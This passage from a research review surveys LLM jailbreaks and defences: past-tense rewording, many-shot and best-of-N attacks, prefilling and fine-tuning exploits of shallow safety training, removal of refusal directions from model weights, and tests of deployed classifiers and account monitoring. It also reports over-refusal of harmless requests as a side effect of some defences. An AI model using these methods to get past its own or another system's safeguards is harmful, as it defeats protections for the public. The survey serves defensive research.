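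Training against one attack gave little protection against rewording requests in the past tense. Developers had trained R2D2 specifically to resist GCG, but it complied with nearly all the requests when they were put in the past tense. Text that GCG had produced using another model succeeded against GPT-4o only 1% of the time, yet GPT-4o was more vulnerable to the past tense than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

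The researchers then retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 5% of the training data and ordinary conversations made up the rest, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 3%. When the refusal examples made up only 2% of the data, the model refused 6% of harmless requests, but the attack still worked 24% of the time.

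This is some of the best evidence for mismatched generalisation, because the researchers changed what the training covered and the weakness disappeared on requests the model had not seen. It also extends the 2023 account by showing that an input can look ordinary and still fall outside safety training. But the experiment doesn't show whether the retrained model had learned a broader rule or had only learned to refuse one more kind of wording.

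Part of the gap may reflect a difficult policy choice. Many questions about past crimes and weapons are legitimate, and a general historical answer may be acceptable even when step-by-step instructions are not. The attack worked best on requests that general knowledge could answer and sometimes failed on very specific ones. The rise in mistaken refusals after retraining suggests that the model had trouble distinguishing acceptable requests from harmful ones.

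Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that refusal generalises more easily between languages than between tenses because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages. They did not test this, and the later results for Bashkir and Tajik show it can't hold for every language.

### Many examples in one prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Anthropic's researchers measured how its effect grew with the number of invented dialogues, n. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to a harmful response, which let them detect a change before any harmful response appeared. The results closely followed

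average of −log P(harmful response) = C × n^(−α) + K.

A lower value means a harmful response is more likely. C sets how hard the model is to jailbreak at the start, α sets how quickly additional dialogues weaken its resistance, and K is the limit the value approaches as the prompt gets longer. If K is zero, the results form a straight line on logarithmic axes, with C setting its height and α its steepness.

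Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that the attack uses the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster and needed fewer dialogues, which supports the 2023 prediction that greater ability can create new vulnerabilities. The examples did not have to match the final request if they were varied enough. Dialogues about discrimination alone failed to unlock requests involving deception, but a varied set that left out deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

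Safety training raised C without reducing α. Even when Anthropic trained models specifically to resist prompts with up to ten harmful dialogues, longer prompts kept eroding the refusals at much the same rate. Raising C can still provide a lot of protection. If K is zero, the number of dialogues needed to reach a given level L is

n = (C / L)^(1/α).

With α = 0.25, for example, doubling C would multiply the number of dialogues needed by 2⁴, or 16. That might be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but the protection would shrink as developers allowed longer ones. Combining the attack with another jailbreak reduced the number of dialogues it needed.

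Retraining was more successful in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including attacks of up to 65 dialogues followed by a proper response. This greatly reduced the slope and often removed it. The retrained model resisted nearly all attacks with 48 dialogues and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than before. The longer training examples may explain why the result differs from Anthropic's, though neither study tested this.

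The model could read only about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text), so the experiment gives little evidence about very long prompts. For one set of requests, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the retrained model would begin to fail at around 256 dialogues, four times as much text as it could read.

Many-shot jailbreaking is a fairly good example of competing objectives, since continuing the pattern in the prompt conflicts with refusing. It also provided a way to measure whether a defence stops an attack or only makes it require a longer prompt, which the 2023 account lacked. A developer who tested the retrained Claude models only with short prompts would have seen the attack fail and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

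### Jailbreaks as alignment towards another goal

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) offers a more mathematical explanation. Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that it scores well on a measure of safe behaviour. An attacker can be seen as doing the reverse while the model is in use, leaving the weights unchanged and searching for prompts that make the model score highly on a measure of unsafe behaviour.

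In their attack, a small language model writes N different additions to a harmful request, and the attacker keeps the one that gets the most harmful response. They prove that the difference between its expected score and that of the best possible attack is at most

D / (N − 1),

where D measures how far the ideal attack text is from what the small model would normally write. With 11 attempts the limit is D/10, and with 101 it is D/100.

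The 2023 account identifies kinds of input on which refusal is likely to fail, but it doesn't predict how an attack improves with more attempts. Beetham and colleagues do, and their prediction doesn't depend on a special disguise. Across six mostly small, older models, their attack's success rate rose from 33% with one attempt to 60% with ten and 79% with 100. On GPT-4.1, it reached 37% after 100 attempts.

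The proof shows that repeated attempts approach the best attack, but even the best attack could fail against a well-protected model. If the small model would almost never write the ideal text, D is large and we can infer little from the limit about a realistic number of attempts. The experiments also measured success by matching keywords in roughly the first 30 tokens of each response, so the rising success rate supports the theory less strongly than it appears to.

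Other work also found that success rises predictably with repeated attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the attack of that name, fitted the success rate with

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b).

This let its researchers forecast results from a tenth as many attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found a limit to such forecasts. Such a curve describes many requests of varying difficulty. In a finite test, the hardest request eventually determines the result, and the curve changes shape. The smooth curve therefore partly reflects the mix of requests, and researchers shouldn't extend it far beyond their data.

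The second prediction in Beetham and colleagues is that developers can estimate a model's vulnerability during training, before anyone attacks it. They define a "Safety-Net" as the difference between the harmfulness a fully unsafe model could reach and the harmfulness an attacker can reach starting from the safety-trained one. A larger difference means a safer model. They can't measure it directly, so they prove that it is no greater than

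max(U − S) − min(U − S),

where U and S are a response's scores for unsafe and safe behaviour, and the maximum and minimum are over all possible responses.

They estimated this quantity by generating ten additions to each request and comparing the model's probability of beginning its reply by agreeing under the most and least effective additions. Models with a larger estimate, such as Llama 2 7B, were generally harder to jailbreak than those with a smaller one, such as Falcon 7B, which was easy to break. Pythia 7B was an exception, with a fairly high estimate despite being one of the more vulnerable models.

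Such exceptions are not surprising, because the formula gives only an upper limit on a model's protection. A model with a high value may still have little. The formula would be valuable if it worked on current models, because developers could identify a weakness from a low value without waiting for somebody to publish an attack. So far the evidence is a rough correlation across a few old models.

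### Larger models and reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which gives them a chance to identify harmful requests. OpenAI also trained its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, to reason about its usage policies. Putting harmful requests in the past tense still worked on both about as often as on earlier models. In successful attacks, the reasoning summary often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was about history. As in the tests on rare languages, recognising possible harm did not reliably lead to refusal.

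However, the answers from these models were often less useful to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that o1 sometimes gave general information when the original request asked for a finished text or a detailed method. A yes-or-no success rate partly hides that improvement.

The 2023 explanation still applies to newer models. The scrambling attack that did so well against GPT-5.1 in Fang and colleagues' tests is another case of mismatched generalisation, and it is more useful as a warning about that model than as a new explanation.

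The prediction about scale has held up in part. More capable models understand more of the inputs an attacker might use, as Zhu and colleagues found with ciphers, but tests on harmless questions can't show whether the models also refuse harmful requests written in those forms. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and rare languages often got past refusals but produced poor answers, and warned that such attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at handling these inputs.

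But Wei and colleagues predicted only that scale alone would not solve the problem, and developers have also broadened safety training and added filters. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) introduced an attack that worked well on leading models in May 2026. The researchers told developers about it and later found it much weaker on GPT-5.6 Sol. The older attacks they tested either failed or were blocked by a filter before reaching the model, and the blocked ones don't show how well the model itself has learned to refuse.

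## What attacks showed about how refusal works inside a model

From 2024 onwards, researchers studied what goes wrong inside a model when refusal fails, which competing objectives and mismatched generalisation don't explain. They examined how safety training changes each successive word of a response, and the model's internal activity before the response begins. Some of their explanations cover several attacks, and a few have led to new defences.

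### Safety training that fades after the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. When given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize."

They then tested a version of the same model that had no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For another open model, Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Models learn in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can get most of its effect by teaching the model a few opening words.

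Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to two versions of each model, one with safety training and one without. At every position, they measured how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed. The predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained version predicted much the same continuation as the other.

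The probability of a harmful response h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h).

Training can make this product very small by shrinking only the first factor. In the extreme case, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, so the model never starts a harmful answer but always finishes one that somebody else has started.

Ordinary training methods do little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. People who write example responses don't naturally write one that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so the grader rarely has one to penalise.

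### One weakness behind several attacks

This shallow training helps explain four kinds of attack that researchers had mostly studied separately. The most direct is prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's response. When Qi and colleagues supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

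GCG works towards the same end through the user's prompt, by searching for text that makes the model more likely to start by agreeing. Attacks that sample many responses under different settings don't need this search. If only the opening words of a refusal prevent a harmful answer, at least one of several hundred responses will probably leave them out by chance.

Fine-tuning attacks also have their largest effect on the start of a response. When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed the most from those of the original model. After only six training steps, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. This helps explain why so little retraining can undo safety training that took far more work.

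Shallow training explains why a model continues an answer it has begun, but not why it starts answering when a request is disguised with a cipher or as a question in the past tense. Mismatched generalisation is still the better explanation for these attacks.

### Teaching a model to change course

Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to deepen the training. They wrote 256 examples in which a response begins to comply with a harmful request and then breaks off into a refusal. In half of the training samples, the harmful part was 1 to 100 tokens long, and in the other half the refusal came immediately. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary questions and answers when they retrained Llama 2 7B.

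| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, a second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The retrained model lost little of its usefulness. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining.

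One change to the training weakened three different attacks, which is good evidence that they share a cause. The prefilling results are the least surprising, because the longest test used 40 tokens and the training had covered up to 100. GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests. Qi and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, which they acknowledge might do better.

The retrained model remained vulnerable to hostile fine-tuning, so the researchers proposed a separate restriction on fine-tuning that penalises changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this restriction and 88.9% without it. The restriction sometimes made legitimate fine-tuning less effective. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 2 reached 37.4% accuracy instead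 of 41.7%, although Gemma's accuracy did not fall. A company could impose the restriction on customers who use its fine-tuning service, but someone who has downloaded an open model can leave it out.

### A single direction for refusal

Other work examined what happens inside a model before it writes the first word of its response. As the model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in the numbers, and researchers can measure how strongly that pattern is present in any list.

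In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, for a pattern of internal activity that controls refusal. They compared each model's average activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and selected the one direction in that activity that best controlled refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing a separate set of 100 harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked about the health benefits of yoga with the direction added, it answered that such information could be dangerous.

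The models also kept their other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. A person with access to a model's weights can therefore avoid the large drops in accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured for prompts generated by PAIR.

The direction did not account for every refusal. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests on a HarmBench test when the researchers left out its standard system prompt, but only 22.6% when they included it. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no such gap.

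Arditi and colleagues used the direction to examine how a GCG-style attack string gets past refusal. They ran a small Qwen model on 128 harmful instructions alone, with the attack string added, and with random text of the same length added. The refusal signal stayed strong with the random text but dropped to about the level of a harmless request with the attack string. The parts of the model that contribute most to the signal normally draw on the words of the instruction, but when the attack string was added, they shifted to drawing on the string instead. This account is far more specific than a success rate, but it rests on one model and one attack string.

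### Several directions instead of one

Arditi and colleagues had shown that one direction was enough to control refusal in each model, but not whether it was the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for directions by optimisation instead of by comparing averages, and found many that controlled refusal.

These directions form cones. A cone here is the set of all directions that result from adding together a few basic ones in any non-negative amounts:

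r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0.

The b's are the basic directions, at right angles to one another, and each λ is the amount of its matching b. Every r in the cone should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

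Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers may mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one such direction often weakened the other in later layers. They therefore required that suppressing either direction leave the other unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this stricter condition and still affected refusal, although each additional one had a weaker effect. In a small Gemma model, suppressing several together weakened refusal more than suppressing any one of them, which suggests that they control separate parts of the mechanism.

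To check whether any real prompt could affect these extra directions, the researchers ran GCG with the added aim of weakening one of them. GCG found text that did so, and that text jailbroke the model 36% of the time. The researchers caution that they optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which may have hidden other mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) partly reconciles the two accounts. It compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request was unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, raising both correct and mistaken refusals. The paper's explanation is that the directions share a core of features, while other features shape how the model refuses.

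### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues said they did not know what their direction represented, which might have been refusal, harm or danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) concluded that models represent these two concepts separately.

Researchers compared a model's activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the formatting tokens that separate the instruction from the response. They focused mainly on the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the instruction, activity for accepted harmful requests resembled activity for other harmful requests. By the end of the formatting tokens, it resembled activity for harmless requests the model had accepted. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. Activity at the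 earlier point therefore tracked whether a request was harmful, and activity at the later point tracked whether the model would refuse it.

This gave Zhao and colleagues a direction for harmfulness as well as one for refusal. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Strengthening either could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked models whether a request, such as one for help making a cake, could cause harm, and told them to reply "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

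A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers largely agreed, replying that the direction may simply make the model produce words associated with refusal, and that models may have no deeper concept of declining. This fits the finding that safety training mostly affects the opening words of a response.

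When Zhao and colleagues tested existing jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell for every type they examined, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some. Those jailbreaks got an answer even though the model still represented the request as harmful. Aziz and colleagues later found something similar in rare languages, where models often registered harm, but too weakly to refuse.

Separating the two signals also resolves a conflict that Arditi and colleagues had noticed. They found that attack text sharply weakened the refusal direction, whereas an earlier study had reported that it barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if the earlier study was measuring harmfulness and theirs was measuring refusal.

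### Whether different attacks work in the same way

If every jailbreak weakened the same signal, the published attacks would all demonstrate the same fact. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility more broadly than the earlier studies in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting dataset of 10,800 attempts on five open models with three to eight billion parameters.

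They then trained probes like the one Panfilov and colleagues used to detect dishonesty. Each probe used the last token of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed, before the model had written anything. Half of the attempts in this test succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two.

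The results were much worse for unfamiliar attacks. For each of the ten most successful attacks, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on the other nine and tested them on the one left out. On four of the models, average accuracy was between 41% and 64%, depending on the type of probe. The exception was a Mistral model, at 74% to 79%. Kirch and colleagues say this model had no explicit safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt.

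The features influenced compliance as well as correlating with successful attacks. When the researchers used the probes to adjust the models' activity on 100 plain harmful requests, compliance moved in the expected direction. It averaged 21.0% without adjustment. The best probes raised it to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%, while ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 11.8%. Probes that could detect only a single direction had weaker effects, which also counts against the simplest version of Arditi and colleagues' account.

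However, accuracy may understate how much carries over. Each held-out test contained 300 attempts, apparently one for each request, so successes and failures were probably unequal in number. Suppose an attack works on 20% of requests, and an unfamiliar style of prompt leads the probe to predict success every time. Its accuracy would be 20%, even if it gave the real successes higher scores than the failures. Aziz and colleagues found this kind of shift between languages. Kirch and colleagues report accuracy, but not how well the probes ranked successes above failures. They also accept that a universal feature might exist that their probes could not detect.

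The study is still good evidence against treating all jailbreaks as one repeated finding. It does not show that the 35 methods exploit 35 different mechanisms, because it left out one attack at a time and did not group the attacks by cause.

Some differences between attacks may also be specific to the model tested. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examined 150 small models. They started with 75 models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. The three models in each set differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. Two copies of each model then received the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. The researchers gave every model more than 3,200 jailbreak prompts, recorded how often each prompt got past refusal, and compared the models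 in pairs.

Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, hardly higher than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. Only 27% of model pairs from different runs had the same most effective attack template, out of 91.

Correlations around 0.8 still mean that the models share much of their vulnerability. But small differences between attacks are unreliable. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order was reversed in another training run on the same data 25.3% of the time. The 5% improvements that Rando complains about could easily disappear if a developer trained the same model again. Claims about mechanisms call for the same caution, since Kirch and colleagues had only one version of each model. Chang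 and colleagues could test only models with up to a billion parameters, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

### Defences built on these findings

If a model often represents a request as harmful without refusing it, a developer could train it to connect its harmfulness and refusal signals. Chua, Wu and colleagues did this in *HARC* (2026), after examining how three older attacks affected each signal in Llama 3.1 8B. A role-play prompt weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR weakened the harmfulness signal, and an attack that presents the request as a programming task weakened both.

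Prompts from PAIR activated the refusal direction but still succeeded, which is hard to explain if that direction alone decides whether a model refuses. Chua and colleagues also measured activity during the response and found that, under role-play and PAIR, both signals became strong within the first 32 tokens, but the model kept answering. This is expected if training is shallow, because the model has had little practice at stopping once it has started.

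HARC fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests produce both signals together. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref are the strengths of the two signals and m is the required minimum. The penalty is zero once both signals reach m. Harmless prompts have the opposite penalty, which discourages either signal. The same rules apply to the first part of the response, in case the model registers the harm only as it writes.

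Chua and colleagues tested a defence called HARC against four attacks. It cut the attacks' average success rate from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Some other defences stopped more attacks but made the models far less useful. One of them, RepBend, cut the average to 1.9% on Qwen, but the model then refused every harmless request in two tests of mistaken refusals. With HARC, Llama refused 3.5% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, down from 10.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data stopped fewer attacks and raised mistaken refusals to 23.9%.

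The averages hide HARC's failure against the programming attack, which still succeeded 29.0% of the time on Llama (down from 35.0%) and 34.0% on Qwen (down from 41.7%). HARC strengthens a signal that already exists, and these prompts produced hardly any. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the attack's success rate fell more, from 68.8% to 24.2%, while the other three attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

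Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC, so it offers little protection to a model whose weights are public. Chua and colleagues also tested it only against existing attacks, none of them designed to defeat it.

Other defences try to extend safety training further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly they avoid each successive token of an unsafe answer. Across three models, the total effect was about three times as large as with a standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also resisted prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) works without teaching the model any new refusal behaviour. Partway through the response, it inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.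 The model's activity at that marker distinguishes harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than its activity on the words of the answer, and the difference grows as a harmful answer gets longer.

A developer can also read the harmfulness signal and use it in place of a separate safeguard classifier. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector and tested it on persuasive prompts that had jailbroken a Qwen2 model. It identified 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained for this job, identified 17.8%. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the signal. Such a detector would presumably do poorly on the programming attack, for the same reason HARC did.

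### How much of this required new attacks

Most of these discoveries came from studying old attacks with better tools. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction using plain requests and no jailbreaks. Kirch and colleagues took all 35 of their methods from earlier work, and the attacks that Chua and colleagues examined date from 2023 and 2024. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to test whether a prompt could affect a direction they had already identified, and a slightly stronger version of GCG would not have helped them more.

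The work on shallow training depended more on new attacks. Qi and colleagues could identify a common weakness because several different methods had already exposed it. The prefilling attack, which others had published only shortly before, was the most direct test of the idea. Three of the researchers, including Qi, had worked on the 2023 paper that showed how easily fine-tuning undoes safety training.

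Unusual attacks also reveal what a defence has missed. Without the programming attack, the average attack success rate against HARC on Llama would have been below 3%, and HARC's dependence on an existing harmfulness signal would have been much harder to see. Another version of PAIR would not have exposed that dependence. This supports Rando's distinction between new kinds of attack and variations on old ones, although the programming attack might have looked like another disguise when it appeared.

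Probes could help researchers tell whether a new attack uses a familiar weakness or a new one. If a probe trained on published attacks predicts when a new attack will succeed, the new attack probably uses a familiar weakness. If the probe fails, the attack is worth studying more closely. Researchers would need to check both the probe's accuracy and how well it ranks the attempts, and repeat the test on more than one training run.

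## Whether deployed models have become harder to jailbreak

Most of the research on how refusal fails used open models running without other safeguards. Claude and ChatGPT run inside larger systems that screen conversations and monitor accounts, so a jailbreak has to get past those checks too. Since 2024, the best-defended systems have become much harder to jailbreak, at least on the subjects their developers worry about most. People can still jailbreak other systems with methods put together from public forums.

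### The layers around a deployed model

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company uses classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. A classifier blocks the response if it detects a potentially harmful request about computer security or a harmful answer to one.

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier will usually reach material inside this margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. A wider margin gives more protection but blocks more legitimate requests, and Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than at any earlier launch.

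In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what these classifiers should block. They should always block requests for things like ransomware or the sabotage of power and water supplies. They should also block legitimate security work that could do great harm, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, until Anthropic has a better way to tell who is asking. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is less worrying, though the classifiers still block a large share of these requests. They should allow debugging and repairing known flaws.

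Account monitoring works over a longer period. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. Monitoring is most useful against attacks that need many attempts, because the company may notice the failed attempts before one succeeds.

Some developers also invite outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's bug bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks requires secrecy, but after the trouble over Fable 5 the company opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks related to computer security. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)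 don't accept jailbreaks through their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic published its first large test of this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what content to permit and restrict. Language models wrote examples based on the rules, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them, so the company can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples. According to the paper, the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. This helps because safety training does little to stop a model that has already begun a harmful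 answer.

For two months, 183 people tried to get past a prototype of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic tested a more lenient version on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, and 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. The lenient version raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

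In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a lenient version. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are therefore weak evidence of how much protection a company can offer while keeping its product usable.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), was meant to reduce this conflict. The original output classifier looked at a response without the rest of the conversation, so it could miss a harmful answer that seemed innocent on its own. The new classifier reads the response and the conversation together. A check that uses less computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The system also uses linear probes on the main model's internal activity. It needed a fortieth of the computation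 of the new classifier used alone, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to all eight target questions.

A jailbreak that got six full answers out of eight would not meet this demanding definition of a successful attack, although six answers might be very useful to somebody. Anthropic justifies the definition by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps, so a person who needs help throughout would need a jailbreak that works reliably. Anthropic also ran these tests on its own product, which makes the results of outside testers more important.

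### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models in partnership with their developers, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI credits additional layers of safeguards, including classifiers, and faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers find.

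This roughly fortyfold increase was measured on a single pair of systems and only for requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also warns that a model's compliance may be a poor measure of danger, because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. Progress was also uneven. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that AISI's experts needed five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.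 AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

Results from 2026 don't show a further steady rise. The Decoder, a news site, reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious computer-security request in the test. This doesn't show a decline from the earlier seven hours, because the subject and probably the conditions were different. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the test, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to a summary of OpenAI's July 2026 documentation by the security vendor Penligent, AISI also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. It developed some within hours, but with extensive "grey-box" access, meaning help or information that ordinary users lack.

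Attackers who adapt to a defence usually do much better than published tests suggest. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 published defences they tested. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. When Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's deployed classifier, most of them rarely got past it, but AISI's attack did so at least 92% of the time.

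AISI's researchers also found that their attack triggers the classifier many times while searching for a prompt that works. A company that monitors whole accounts can use those repeated triggers, which a classifier that judges each conversation separately can't do. The result therefore shows a weakness in classifiers used alone and supports combining them with account monitoring.

### Large differences between companies

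An attacker who can't jailbreak one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in four leading models. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI's software combined components of known attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models.

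Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break. An attack that worked in every subject cost $58, and one for computer security alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000.

Yet AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. The two results are compatible, because FAR.AI simulated a low-skilled attacker who recombines known methods, while AISI's experts had better access and developed attacks specifically for the system. OpenAI may also have fixed some weaknesses before FAR.AI ran its test. FAR.AI says that a good result doesn't certify a model as secure, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

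Some developers had not fixed even a known attack. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on the new one without changes.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures. In November 2026 the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are low, but they describe one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

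1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%.

The real figure could be much lower, because some requests may fail every time and the company may close the account long before the fiftieth attempt. Nobody can convert Gray Swan's percentages into AISI's hours or FAR.AI's dollars without knowing whether either happens.

### Whether the progress is scientific

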